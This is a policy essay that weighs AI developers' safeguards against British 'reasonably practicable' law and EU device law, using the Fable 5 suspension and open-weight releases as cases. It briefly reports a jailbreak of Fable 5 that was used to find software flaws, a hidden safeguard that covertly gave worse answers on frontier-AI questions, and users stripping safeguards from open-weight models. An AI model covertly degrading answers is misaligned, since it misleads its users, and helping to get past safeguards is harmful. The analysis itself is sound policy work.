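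If superintelligence would prevent every death, delaying it by six weeks would result in about seven million more deaths, or about 0.09% of the world's population. The delay would therefore save lives overall if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.09 percentage points. But one company's delay might not postpone superintelligence worldwide by six weeks, and the model it holds back may not be the one that cures ageing.

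For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This would make internal use the main period for safety work. The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this plan because a dangerous model can cause harm before its developer deploys it.

Bostrom does not claim that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds the best date all things considered. In a note introducing the paper online, he explains that he left out important factors, including an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk. His earlier work showed that even very long delays could be best if future generations counted and the delay made extinction less likely. He apparently also wrote, in the online discussion of the paper, that he would not necessarily endorse a view limited to people now alive. Bostrom accepts that the best delay could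 grow to as much as 50 years if other medical advances greatly extended life first. A critic complains that he does not estimate how likely those advances are.

The surgical comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides for herself whether to take the risk, but a developer that launched superintelligence would make that decision for everyone, including people who would rather wait.

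### Saunders's demand for overwhelming evidence

Saunders argues that nobody should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit, and he would put the burden of proof on the developer. In his view, the developer should study the benefits as rigorously as the risks, include the costs to the rest of society, and have independent people review the case. Benefits of 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, but ten times might be if the developer was confident that its calculations were not wrong by a factor of ten.

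Saunders's margin resembles the British test at a disproportion factor of 10. If withholding a model counts as a safeguard, the developer may release it only when the value lost by withholding it exceeds ten times the harm prevented. Saunders's margin likewise permits release only when the benefits exceed ten times the harm. But HSE counts only the developer's own losses as the cost of withholding, whereas Saunders counts the benefits to everyone.

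Applying the tenfold margin to Bostrom's simplest model gives the following limits on the chance of extinction:

| Life expectancy if superintelligence succeeds | Limit if benefits only have to exceed harm | Limit if benefits must be ten times the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 77% |
| 60 years | 33% | 5% |

The assumed life expectancy matters more than the margin. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, even a tenfold margin permits an enormous risk. Saunders's requirement of equal rigour is therefore a stronger objection to Bostrom than the margin is, because nobody has evidence for that life expectancy that would satisfy an independent reviewer. Saunders also thinks that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world would probably have been too high for the first nuclear test.

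One reader replied that a tenfold margin would cripple honest developers. The reader argued that AI companies protect their technical secrets poorly, so their work already creates a large risk because a dangerous group could steal them. Even a fairly responsible company might need to spend a crippling amount on security before its benefits were ten times the expected harm from theft. The reader conceded that a policy could be crippling and still be right. A separate comment suggested asking instead how many independent people had examined the decision and how far they agreed.

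In the same discussion, someone who appears to be Saunders withdrew the tenfold margin for existential risk and proposed requiring something closer to a 95% chance that the decision would do more good than harm, after allowing for the developer's bias. This standard is less strict for a developer that faces a small risk of disaster but is confident of large benefits. But it would permit a gamble with a 96% chance of a modest gain and a 4% chance of extinction, which the British test would be very unlikely to allow.

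Amodei rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it, because careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If an activity was essential to the business, HSE would also ask how to do it rather than whether to do it, but the developer would then need evidence that its precautions worked. Saunders suggests that developers write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop racing and how they would do it. That would give an inspector a plan to check against the developer's test results, which a general promise to stop if safety proves impossible does not.

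## Judging the argument that competitors will release anyway

A developer that has to install classifiers or postpone a release may object that its competitors will do neither. This objection could mean that the safeguard would ruin the company, that attackers would use a competitor's model instead, or that less careful developers would take the lead. The British test treats these three claims differently.

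### Financial ruin

HSE disregards a duty-holder's finances, so a developer cannot refuse a safeguard on the grounds that competitors without the safeguard would drive it out of business. It can, however, count the profit it loses when customers leave as part of the safeguard's cost. The hypothetical classifiers cost £100 million a year and prevent £36 million of harm. At a disproportion factor of 10, the developer could refuse them only if it also lost more than £260 million a year in profit. A loss that large seems unlikely, because most users would never notice the classifiers.

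OpenAI accepted large overheads in 2026 while competing with other frontier developers. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses computation equal to roughly 20% of the computation it covers. The company also reported that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it still released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks later.

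### Attackers who can switch models

The claim that attackers would use another model concerns the safeguard's benefit. That benefit depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, including competitors' models. If a competitor's unprotected model is just as helpful and every attacker would switch to it, the hypothetical classifiers prevent no deaths, and the developer may refuse them whatever disproportion factor applies.

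The argument gets weaker if the competitor's model is less helpful. In the table below, every attacker the classifiers block switches to the competitor.

| Chance of success with the competitor's model | Deaths prevented a year | Benefit (£m) | Ratio of cost to benefit | At a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (no help) | 18 | 36 | 2.8 | Must install |
| 0.2% | 9 | 18 | 5.6 | Must install |
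| 0.25% | 4.5 | 9 | 11 | May refuse |
| 0.28% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 28 | May refuse |

To refuse the safeguard, the developer must show that the competitor's model supplies more than about 72% of the help or, if the two models are equally good, that more than about 72% of attackers would switch to the competitor's. It needs this evidence for the particular harm, because a competitor with weak protection against hacking requests may have strong protection against biological ones.

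The argument that competitors will release anyway applies only where someone chooses between models. A competitor's poorly controlled model does not make a developer's own model less likely to escape. If each of two models has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing a disaster, securing one roughly halves the total risk. Extinction can happen only once, so a competitor with a 10% chance of causing it would reduce the value of the developer's safeguard, but only by about 10%.

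The result also depends on the baseline's date. Suppose that ten successive models, from various companies, each add 0.02 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. Classifiers on any one of them would prevent 1.8 deaths a year, worth £3.6 million, so even at a disproportion factor of 10 its developer could refuse to spend £100 million on them. After ten releases, an attacker's chance of success would have risen by the full 0.2 points, and no developer would have had to install a safeguard.

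Measuring a model against a fixed baseline keeps competitors' releases from affecting the result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures how much a model helps with biological threats relative to the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used the online resources available in 2023. But OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models when they decide whether its safeguards are sufficient, so a competitor's release can still affect their decision.

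### Losing the lead to less careful developers

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protection, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace. Responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe.

A railway operator can ignore passengers who switch to cars because of higher fares. By the same reasoning, a developer should leave the effect of a competitor gaining a lead out of its assessment, because it does not control what the competitor would do with that lead.

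The argument also needs evidence that the safeguard would slow the developer enough for a less careful company to take the lead, and that this company would then cause more harm than the safeguard would have prevented. Classifiers that add 5% to running costs would hardly slow a developer, though a long pause might. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei's view that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic still delayed its next model by six weeks, which suggests that it did not expect a delay of that length to decide the race.

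Any developer can believe that it is more careful than the others, so if that belief excused it from a safeguard, every developer could claim the excuse. The argument may still be correct in a particular case, and a test that ignored it could then do harm. But a government is better placed to judge this than a company that would save money if the argument were accepted.

### Two developers with the same excuse

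Suppose two developers, A and B, sell equally capable models, and classifiers would cost each £100 million a year. Ten attackers a year use whichever model is easier to misuse. The other figures come from the biological example.

| A's classifiers | B's classifiers | Chance of success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.3% | 30 |
| Yes | No | 0.3% | 30 |
| No | Yes | 0.3% | 30 |
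| Yes | Yes | 0.12% | 12 |

If B has no classifiers, A's classifiers would prevent no deaths, so A may refuse them. B can make the same argument if A has none. Both calculations are correct, but the two sets of classifiers together would prevent 18 deaths a year and remove 90% of the risk that the models add.

If B already has classifiers, A's would prevent all 18 deaths. The ratio of cost to benefit is then 2.8, so under a disproportion factor of 10 A must install them. The test therefore requires each developer to have classifiers only if the other already does. Without a legal duty, neither has a financial reason to install them first, because each would pay £100 million to protect strangers and would protect nobody unless the other did the same.

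A regulator could avoid this by assessing both developers together. The combined cost is £200 million and the combined benefit is £36 million. That ratio of 5.6 is below a disproportion factor of 10, so both must install the classifiers. The plaintiff's lawyers in *Edwards* made a similar point about counting all the miners as well as all the mines.

A combined assessment does not always favour the safeguard. With four developers of the same size, the cost would be £400 million and the ratio about 11, so they could refuse the safeguard. But classifier costs depend mainly on traffic. If the four developers shared the customers that one of them would otherwise serve, they would pay about £100 million in total.

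### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI has said in advance when it might weaken its safeguards because of a competitor. Its clause applies if another developer produces or releases a model with High or Critical capability, OpenAI's two levels of dangerous ability, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
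- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to validate this.

The last condition stops two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other in turn, because neither may adopt weaker safeguards than the other. It gives much less protection when a competitor has no safeguards at all, since almost any safeguard would then meet the condition. Protection in that case depends mainly on the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI does not define what counts as a meaningful increase.

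The clause differs from the British test mainly because it does not mention cost. OpenAI could drop a cheap safeguard that prevented a little harm, whereas a British duty-holder would have to keep it unless the cost was grossly disproportionate. The clause also covers AI self-improvement, where part of the danger is that people lose control of OpenAI's own system, so a competitor's carelessness is a poor reason to accept more of that risk.

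In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and release. In September, when OpenAI classed Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capability, its *Path to Astra* still referred to the April 2025 version of the framework. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was holding back models that needed more work, although this slowed its releases.

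### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's 2025 policy, version 2.2, set a standard for its own models regardless of what others did. If a model needed stronger safeguards and Anthropic could not provide them or an adequate temporary substitute, the company would replace the model with a less capable one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

A footnote made an exception, saying that Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world. The reason given was that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

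Version 3.0 made this reasoning part of the main policy. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from the stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. If Anthropic relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and an account of the benefits of continuing and its efforts to obtain regulation. If marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, must both approve the risk report.

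An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, broadly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
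| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Delay until it matches or exceeds their protection |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix contains no commitment to delay when a careless competitor is close behind or ahead, which is when the argument about competitors matters most. If developers A and B had both adopted it and neither had classifiers, neither would have to install them first. The commitment about better safeguards is also weaker than the British duty, which would normally require Anthropic to install such a safeguard, not just make an effort.

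Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, keeps these commitments. It includes a sentence, added in April, that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety even in cases the appendix does not cover. The Trust can now also request an outside review of a risk report.

### Whether the change was justified

Anthropic argues in its defence that the public cares about the total risk from AI, which one company's promise to stop might not reduce. The new policy is also more open in some respects. Anthropic must say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Under the old footnote, the board only had to consult the Trust before lowering the requirements, but the Trust can now block a decision that depends heavily on marginal risk.

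The timing counts against the change. The 2025 exception, set out in a footnote, applied only if a careless competitor had crossed a threshold or was about to. Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment in February 2026 while acknowledging that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". If such a competitor had appeared, Anthropic could still have used the old exception.

The standard of proof is another weakness. The appendix applies only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell. Because American companies are only a few months apart, it would seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead. Uncertainty therefore tends to release Anthropic from its commitments, whereas under the British test it counts against the duty-holder.

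Anthropic also asks whether its models' benefits to the world justify their risks. This is closer to an ordinary cost-benefit analysis that counts everyone's gains than to a test biased towards safety. A British regulator could accept Anthropic's analysis where it shows that attackers would get the same help elsewhere, but would have much less reason to accept a company's claim that the world is safer if that company stays ahead of its competitors.

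The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November is evidence that the company can act more cautiously than its appendix requires. But nobody outside Anthropic could have used the appendix to insist on the delay.

### A duty on every developer

If the law binds both A and B, a regulator can tell each to assume that the other will comply. On that assumption, A's classifiers would prevent 18 deaths a year, so A must install them, and the same is true of B. If each could assume that the other would break the law, each company's breach would excuse the other's and the duty would achieve nothing. The regulator could also set a single date for both, so that neither lost customers by acting first.

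A shared duty can also reduce costs. Anthropic wants its strongest security measures to defend against the most capable attackers outside a credible safety regime. Companies inside the regime would not need to protect their model weights from one another, so each might be able to spend less on security.

Both companies have asked for common rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, Amodei says voluntary action by individual companies will not be enough. Critics of his proposals asked whether tighter regulation could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the standards. Their concern is a reason for someone other than the leading developers to write the rules, but it does not solve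 A and B's problem.

### Developers outside the law's reach

Some developers, such as a foreign company that publishes open-weight models, would remain beyond the regulator's control. If such a model supplies the same help without safeguards, installing classifiers on A's and B's models might prevent very little harm. The regulator would then have to let A and B refuse, or require the classifiers for some reason other than the cost test.

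But safeguards on a frontier model still work until a foreign model matches it. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. Suppose A is the only developer at the frontier, and an unprotected foreign model will match its model in six months. Until then, A's classifiers would prevent nine deaths, a benefit valued at £18 million, at a cost of £50 million. The ratio of cost to benefit is still 2.8 because both halve.

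A short lead matters more when a safeguard has one-off costs. If building the classifiers cost another £50 million, the ratio of cost to benefit over six months would be 5.6, and A would still have to install them at a factor of 10. With a lead of only two months, the total cost would be about £67 million and the benefit £6 million. The ratio would be about 11, so A could refuse unless it could spread the building cost over a longer period by using the same classifiers on its next model.

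Amodei also rejects a complete halt to AI development because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. This applies the leadership argument to countries, and a government can consider it in a way that a safety inspector assessing one company cannot. If the government thought a safeguard would shrink the country's lead too much, it could exempt every developer from that safeguard and publicly explain why. The other safeguards, including those that stop a developer's own model from escaping, would remain compulsory.

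## Applying new safeguards to models already released

When a safeguard becomes compulsory for new models, a regulator must decide whether developers have to add it to the models people already use. HSE has long faced the same question with factories and chemical plants, and it does not require an old plant to be as safe as a new one.

### Why an old plant may be less safe

HSE gives four reasons why an old plant may carry more risk than a new one and still satisfy the ALARP test. Fitting a measure to existing equipment may be impracticable or cost much more than designing it in from the start. The installation work can endanger people, and the duty-holder weighs that danger against the later benefit. If the plant will close soon, the measure has little time to prevent harm. A measure can therefore be good practice for every new plant without being reasonably practicable for an old one.

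HSE still expects the plant's owner to compare existing measures with current good practice and, when a code sets a higher standard, to examine whether the plant can meet it. If a full refit is not reasonably practicable, a partial or alternative measure may be.

### Models on the developer's own servers

Most of these reasons carry little weight when users reach a model through the developer's servers.

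| HSE's reason | How far it excuses an older model |
|---|---|
| Practicability of refitting | Hardly at all for classifiers, which leave the model unchanged, but almost completely for filtering the training data |
| Extra cost | Little, if the developer has already built the classifiers for a newer model |
| Risk during the work | Little, because the developer can first run the classifiers without letting them block anything |
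| Remaining life | Only for one-off costs, because running costs end with the model |

Suppose the hypothetical developer has put its biological classifiers on a new model but still sells an older, unprotected one with a tenth of the traffic. The older model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. The protected new model raises it only to 0.12%, so attackers choose the old one. Adding the classifiers to the old model would cut its figure to 0.11%, and attackers could then do no better than 0.12%:

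10 attempts × (0.2% − 0.12%) × 1,000 deaths = 8 deaths prevented a year

That benefit is worth £16 million a year, and the extra computation costs about £10 million, so the classifiers would pass even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. An old model with few users costs little to protect, and every attacker blocked on the new model can switch to the old one.

If the developer planned to retire the old model in three months, the benefit would be £4 million and the running cost £2.5 million. At a disproportion factor of 10, the developer could refuse to add the classifiers only if adapting them cost more than £37.5 million. Some adaptation may be necessary, because engineers have to fit the cheapest design, the probe, to each model. A classifier that reads only text avoids this but needs more computation.

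Filtering the training data is much harder to add after release, because the developer would have to train the model again. For a model with only a few months left in service, the cost of retraining would almost certainly be grossly disproportionate. Classifiers are then the obvious alternative.

Customers' software can also be harder to change than the model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a new defence against distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to copy its abilities. The defence applies to new developer accounts, but existing ones are exempt until future models arrive because the change will affect some customers' own systems. HSE's guidance allows for such a transition, but the exemption also covers any fake accounts that distillers had already opened.

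### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an export-control order barring foreign nationals from both models arrived on 12 June. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that day. Its other models stayed available.

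Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and it objected to treating a narrow jailbreak as grounds for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

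On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports user complaints about restricted coding help and blocked biology questions.

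The restrictions on Anthropic's models affected more than its customers. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that other countries now have a stronger incentive to build their own frontier models.

The suspension shows that a developer can withdraw a deployed model, even one also sold through other companies' cloud services. It is much weaker evidence that withdrawal was reasonable. Anthropic did not say what the 18 days cost, and if its tests were right, attackers could have used other models, so the suspension prevented little harm. A less disruptive response was probably available. A temporary block on reviewing code for flaws, as broad as Fable 5's original block on biology, might have stopped the Amazon technique while leaving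 the model available for other work.

Anthropic has since proposed limits on the government's power to order a withdrawal. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the company's draft bill would let Washington block a model's release or use only with a judge's approval, and only if there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that no other agency or official could suspend a model. On Anthropic's account of the jailbreak, the June order would have failed the bill's test. The British duty applies to much smaller risks, so it could require a developer to act long before a judge could approve a block under the bill.

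### When a developer may relax a safeguard

HSE lets a duty-holder relax a control when circumstances change, provided that the risk stays ALARP. In since-withdrawn guidance for hazardous installations, HSE said such relaxation would be exceptional. Its examples were new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people had thought, and a significant fall in the number of people at risk. The hypothetical developer could not remove its classifiers just to save £100 million a year, for the same reason that it had to install them.

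AI developers adjust safeguards on live models much more often than HSE's word "exceptional" suggests. Anthropic, for example, changed Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, two months after the model's release. It spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, with advice from internal and external experts, before retraining the classifier. If the new version only separates harmless questions from dangerous ones more accurately, the risk does not rise and the change meets HSE's condition. An inspector could confirm this only with the miss rates, which Anthropic did not report.

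The looser cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, are harder to justify. Anthropic expects them to intervene about 60% less often per session in its coding tool than Fable 5's earlier safeguards did. But part of that drop comes from letting users search for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards restricted. The June tests give some support for allowing this, much like HSE's example of the less toxic substance, because weaker models could find the same flaws, but those flaws were simple. Anthropic says the underlying model is better than any other at finding vulnerabilities, so it may also find flaws that no weaker model could.

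Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard that gave deliberately worse answers to some questions about building frontier AI models. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reports that the company apologised and made the restriction visible, while warning that users might see more false alarms. People trying to evade a visible block can tell when they have failed, so the developer should check whether the safeguard is still as effective.

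### Open-weight models and the day of release

A developer cannot make any of these corrections to copies of an open-weight model that other people hold. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

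Users can leave out the classifiers, and they can also train the model further to remove its refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. HSE expects duty-holders to consider a project's whole life cycle and foreseeable human behaviour, so a developer should assume that someone will alter its model and should base the release decision on what the altered version could do.

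It also has to count the harm from every year in which people might misuse the model. Suppose the developer releases the hypothetical biological model openly, attackers strip out its safeguards, and the model stays useful to them for five years. At 20 added deaths a year, the total is 100 deaths, valued at £200 million. At a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to withhold the weights unless doing so cost it more than £2 billion. If better software doubled the model's help to attackers from the second year, the total would be 180 deaths and the cost limit would rise to £3.6 billion. The totals would be lower if other models soon offered the same help.

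A developer that gives its model weights away would struggle to show that withholding them would cost it £2 billion, because users' losses do not count.

Casper and colleagues suggest releasing such models in stages, with only partial access at first. The developer can then watch for unexpected uses while there is still time to change its safeguards or plans. This is especially valuable under the British test, because the developer gets the information before the decision becomes irreversible.

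### Safeguards built into the weights

Since users can remove external safeguards, researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model itself. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats before training. A program first flagged documents containing suspect terms. In one version, a small language model then checked some of those documents and restored the harmless ones. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage.

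The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the filters. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They did much worse on questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had withstood. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts a finished model's handling of dangerous subjects.

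Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example from a web search. Circuit breaking helped, but no defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied documents. Filtering also appears unsuited to preventing behaviour such as toxic language, which requires no specialised knowledge. The study's models were much weaker than frontier models, and its tests measured knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

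Later results differ on how durable filtering is. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. This slowed their largest models' learning of the subject by a factor of 7,000, measured in computation, and the effect grew with model size.

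A safeguard with a large relative effect can still be cheap to reverse. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biological models. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. Further training on the missing data restored their performance for about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data could also reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100.

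The data may be a bigger obstacle than the computation. O'Brien and colleagues note that the research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and they think truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. The cost and difficulty would stop many novices but not a well-funded group with its own biologists. How filtering is implemented also matters, since Casper and colleagues cite research that found it ineffective when applied to gpt-oss.

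A safeguard this fragile can still be compulsory because it is cheap. Filtering took 0.83% of the computation in *Deep Ignorance*. At that share, it would cost about £4 million for the hypothetical model if training cost £500 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to filter if this prevented at least £400,000 of harm, or 0.2 deaths over the model's life, which is 0.2% of the 100 deaths in the five-year example. The calculation leaves out any sales lost because the filter removed useful knowledge. A filter can pass this cost test and still be too weak to justify an open release.

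### Duties after an open release

Once the weights are public, the developer's duty covers only what it can still control or mitigate. The developer can stop distributing a model that proves dangerous and ask hosting sites to do the same. Casper and colleagues say that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible, although existing copies survive.

The developer can also publish a warning and a corrected version. This should work fairly well for a fault that harms the model's own users, such as encouraging self-harm, because most of them have a reason to switch. It does little to prevent deliberate misuse, since an attacker will keep using the old version.

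Supporting defenders is more useful against attackers. A developer that learns its model can find a certain kind of software flaw could warn the makers of the affected software and give them a stronger model to help fix it. It could also fund research into tracing altered copies and set up a way for outsiders to report incidents. These measures cost little compared with the original training, so the developer could rarely refuse them as grossly disproportionate.

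The developer has the most control over its next model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that companies committed to open release must accept responsibility for building safeguards that last after distribution, though it acknowledges that the methods are at an early stage. If people quickly stripped the safeguards from one model, its developer could not claim it was unforeseeable that they would do the same to the next. The developer might then have to keep the next model on its own servers until it had safeguards that could withstand such attempts.

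## "As far as possible" and "reasonably practicable" in European law

The British test is what is reasonably practicable, whereas EU law on medical devices requires manufacturers to reduce risk "as far as possible" (AFAP). The first draft of the EU's AI Act used the same phrase. By then, regulators and manufacturers had argued for years over whether it allowed cost to be considered at all.

### How European device law rejected ALARP

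Medical device makers manage risk under an international standard, ISO 14971, whose 2007 edition let them reduce a risk to "as low as reasonably practicable". According to *14971 and afap*, a discussion among regulatory professionals, "practicable" had a technical part, whether the manufacturer could reduce the risk at all, regardless of cost, and an economic part, whether it could do so without making the device too expensive for people to use. HSE, by contrast, disregards whether a product remains viable.

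In November 2010 the European Commission formally objected to the standard. This mattered because manufacturers that followed a recognised European standard could presume that they met the matching parts of EU law. The European standards body CEN then published *Medical devices* (2012), a new European edition that left the main text unchanged but added annexes listing seven points on which the standard departed from EU law. On the third point, CEN stated that the law required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations". Manufacturers could no longer use ALARP to argue that a measure cost too much.

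Under the annexes, a manufacturer also could not ignore negligible risks or stop once its first protective measure had brought a risk down to an acceptable level. It had to apply the remaining types of protection unless they would not improve safety.

Notified bodies, which certify devices, complained that a strict reading left it unclear when to stop reducing risk. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) warned that this could restrict patients' access to safe, affordable devices. It also cited a recital, an introductory passage in the directive, that requires anyone interpreting "reducing" risk to take account of "technical and economical considerations" compatible with a high level of protection. The recital is a strong argument against the claim that the law left no room for cost, although recitals only help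 to interpret duties and do not create them.

The group proposed that manufacturers could stop adding safety measures when they had met a European standard for that kind of device or, failing that, another recognised standard. If neither existed, they could rely on past data, best medical practice and the state of the art. They could also stop when further measures would not improve safety. Two-thirds of the group's 18 members came from manufacturers or their trade associations, and the Commission did not accept the paper.

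The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices kept AFAP but defined it as reducing risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current. The manufacturer does not have to reduce the unit's power so far that it becomes useless. The definition limits the duty to reduce risk according to what the patient would lose, regardless of the manufacturer's costs.

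The 2019 edition of the international standard still allows a manufacturer's policy to use either ALARP or AFAP, according to a note quoted in *Medical Device Risk Management*, by the device design company StarFish Medical. But a company that sells in Europe must meet the stricter European rule.

### The Commission's case against the United Kingdom

The Commission had also sued the United Kingdom over the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act. An EU directive of 1989 requires employers to ensure the safety and health of their workers, without that qualification. According to Agence Europe's *Court accepts "reasonably practicable" qualification in British legislation* (2007), the Commission argued that the British phrase gave employers an "escape clause".

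The European Court of Justice dismissed the case, C-127/05, on 14 June 2007. A summary, *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*, explains that the directive imposes a general duty of safety but does not require no-fault liability, which would hold an employer responsible even for accidents it could not have prevented. The Commission had not shown that the British qualification breached that duty.

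The European Court left the British test in force without endorsing the way it treats cost. McDonald (2007), in *Being reasonable*, reports that the Commission lost because its argument was not clear enough or well enough supported by evidence, and he warns that the matter might not end there. The case also concerned only employers' duties to their workers, not to the public. The ruling was therefore narrower than HSE suggested in *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), which announced that the court had upheld a key element of British law.

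### How Article 9 of the AI Act changed

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage the risks of those systems. The Commission's 2021 draft would have required them to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible through adequate design and development". Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that the draft followed the language of the device regulation but omitted the definition that protects the balance of benefit and risk. Without that definition, a provider might have had to adopt a measure that made its system much less useful.

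In 2022 the Council, which represents national governments, proposed limiting Article 9 to risks that a provider could "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through the system's design or by supplying technical information. In June 2023 the European Parliament replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible". It also wanted providers to weigh safety measures against the system's benefits and to ensure that the remaining risk was "reasonably judged to be acceptable".

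The final text combines parts of these proposals. The European Commission's *Article 9*, its online copy of the provision, has these three passages:

- Paragraph 3 limits the article to risks "which may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through design, development or technical information.
- Paragraph 4 calls for "an appropriate balance in implementing the measures".
- Paragraph 5(a) requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development".

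Article 9 still requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", but it omits the word "reasonably", which Parliament had included in that phrase, and Parliament's proposal on weighing benefits. It does not mention cost or gross disproportion.

"Technically feasible" may be no less demanding than "as far as possible", since a measure can be technically feasible and ruinously expensive. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought Parliament's phrase would be workable only if read together with other references to reasonableness. They thought its advantage was that the Commission had no record of interpreting it literally. A provider refusing a measure because of its cost would have to rely on "reasonably" in paragraph 3 and "appropriate balance" in paragraph 4.

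### Which systems Article 9 covers

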